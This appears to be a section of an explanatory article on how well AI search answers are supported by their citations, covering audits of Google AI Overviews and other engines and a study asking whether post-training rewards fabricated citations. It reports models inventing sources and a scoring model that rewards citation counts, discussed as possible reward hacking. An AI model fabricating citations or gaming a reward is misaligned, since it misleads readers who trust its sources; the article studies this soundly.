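AI Overviews are the short AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. They are much shorter than a research report, but their error rate matters because, according to Google, more than 2 billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into atomic claims and had Grok 4.1 Fast compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

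| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| The pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that lacked support. In one overview, Google described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In another, it said the ticket seller AXS had tickets for Coachella, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, and in 2.7%, fewer than half of the claims had support.

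The true rate could be lower than 11%, because the researchers couldn't collect posts and videos from social media, which made up 14% of the citations. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because it counts claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them. In the climate category, only 48% of claims passed, mostly because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

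The overall rate of unsupported claims could also be higher. Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with only two, both of which overstated the support. But the two supportive verdicts cover 89% of all claims, and a sample of 40 is too small to estimate a low error rate precisely. If 5% of the claims that Grok accepted were actually unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%.

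Citing more credible sources might not improve support, since Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited pages and whether they supported the claims. Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, but only 74 overviews were on that topic. Just over half of the searches were about sports, so the 11% is an estimate for topics in the news that spring and may not hold for ordinary Google searches.

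### Earlier audits of AI search

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of AI search, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. People judged all the results and found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

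It's tempting to set that 51.5% beside the 89% for AI Overviews and conclude that AI search has improved enormously. It may well have improved, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Applying each audit's rules to the bridge article shows how much of a difference the rules make:

| Audit | What has to support what | Bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| *Cited but Not Verified* | each cited page alone, the whole sentence | 4 of 9 citations (44%) |
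| Liu and colleagues, citation recall | the sentence's own citations together, the whole sentence | 5 of 10 sentences (50%) |
| Xu and colleagues | all the pages cited anywhere, each distinct atomic claim | 6 of 9 claims (67%) |

The last method gives the highest score because it ignores where the citations are, so S3 and S4 both pass, and because it gives S9 credit for the closure. The audits also differ in their judges and questions, so a 20-point gap between two of them could easily come from the method.

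In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify where a passage came from. Its researchers gave each tool an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. That figure isn't a rate of unsupported claims, because a tool could fail this test and still cite pages that support what it writes.

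Liu and colleagues also asked their annotators how useful each answer seemed. The engines whose answers seemed more useful had less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. This figure appears to compare the averages of just four engines, and with so few data points, even a correlation this strong is compatible with almost no relationship. The proposed explanation is that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text nearly always matches its source, as Gao and colleagues later confirmed with copied passages, but it often doesn't answer the question.

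### Whether training rewards fabricated citations

If people prefer answers that look well sourced and don't check the sources, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent citations. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The usual, simpler explanation of fabricated citations is that the model can't recall a suitable source and produces something plausible instead.

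Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared these explanations in a pre-registered study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. He used 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research, split equally among well-known sources, real but obscure ones, and ones that don't exist. Three families of open models answered them without a search tool. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three later versions from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

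On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect:

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| The question, with a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

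Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources. Post-trained models then fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, 28 points less than when the prompt asked for citations, and the request itself must explain that difference. Base models had a low rate because they mostly stopped citing anything, so it isn't evidence of honesty. A fourth base model, added later, behaved like the post-trained ones, and its rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

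Naboulsi also tested whether a careless reward would favor the models that fabricate sources. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible, and gave it no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the final version's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The scoring model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, as Zhu and colleagues' training reward partly does.

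These results fit reward hacking, but also other explanations. Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that can't look anything up can only satisfy a request for two citations by recalling them or making them up. The study didn't change the reward in any training run, so it can't separate instruction following from reward hacking. Its most specific prediction also failed. Naboulsi expected that if training rewards fabrication, fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure sources, where a real answer exists but is hard to recall. It rose about as steeply for well-known ones. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With three more models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

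The timing also fits poorly with the reward-hacking account. Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Later training against a reward added comparatively little. The example answers could have come from models trained to score well with a grader, but this study has no evidence about that.

The percentages are also less certain than the differences between them. The judge, a language model with web search, caught 78% of the fabrications in a sample that Naboulsi labelled alone, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were fabricated. Partway through the work the judge became stricter, and the share of citations it flagged rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. A repeat test on 500 citations found no sign that this shift affected some prompts more than others, but the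 test was too small to rule that out.

These results don't show how often a deep research system invents a source, because the models here had no search. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the leading models could search, and at least 94% of their links worked. The judge here also never used its label for a real source that doesn't support the claim, which is the more common failure once a model can search. Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a reward that counts citations and one with a reward that also checks whether the cited works exist, and compare how often each copy invents sources.
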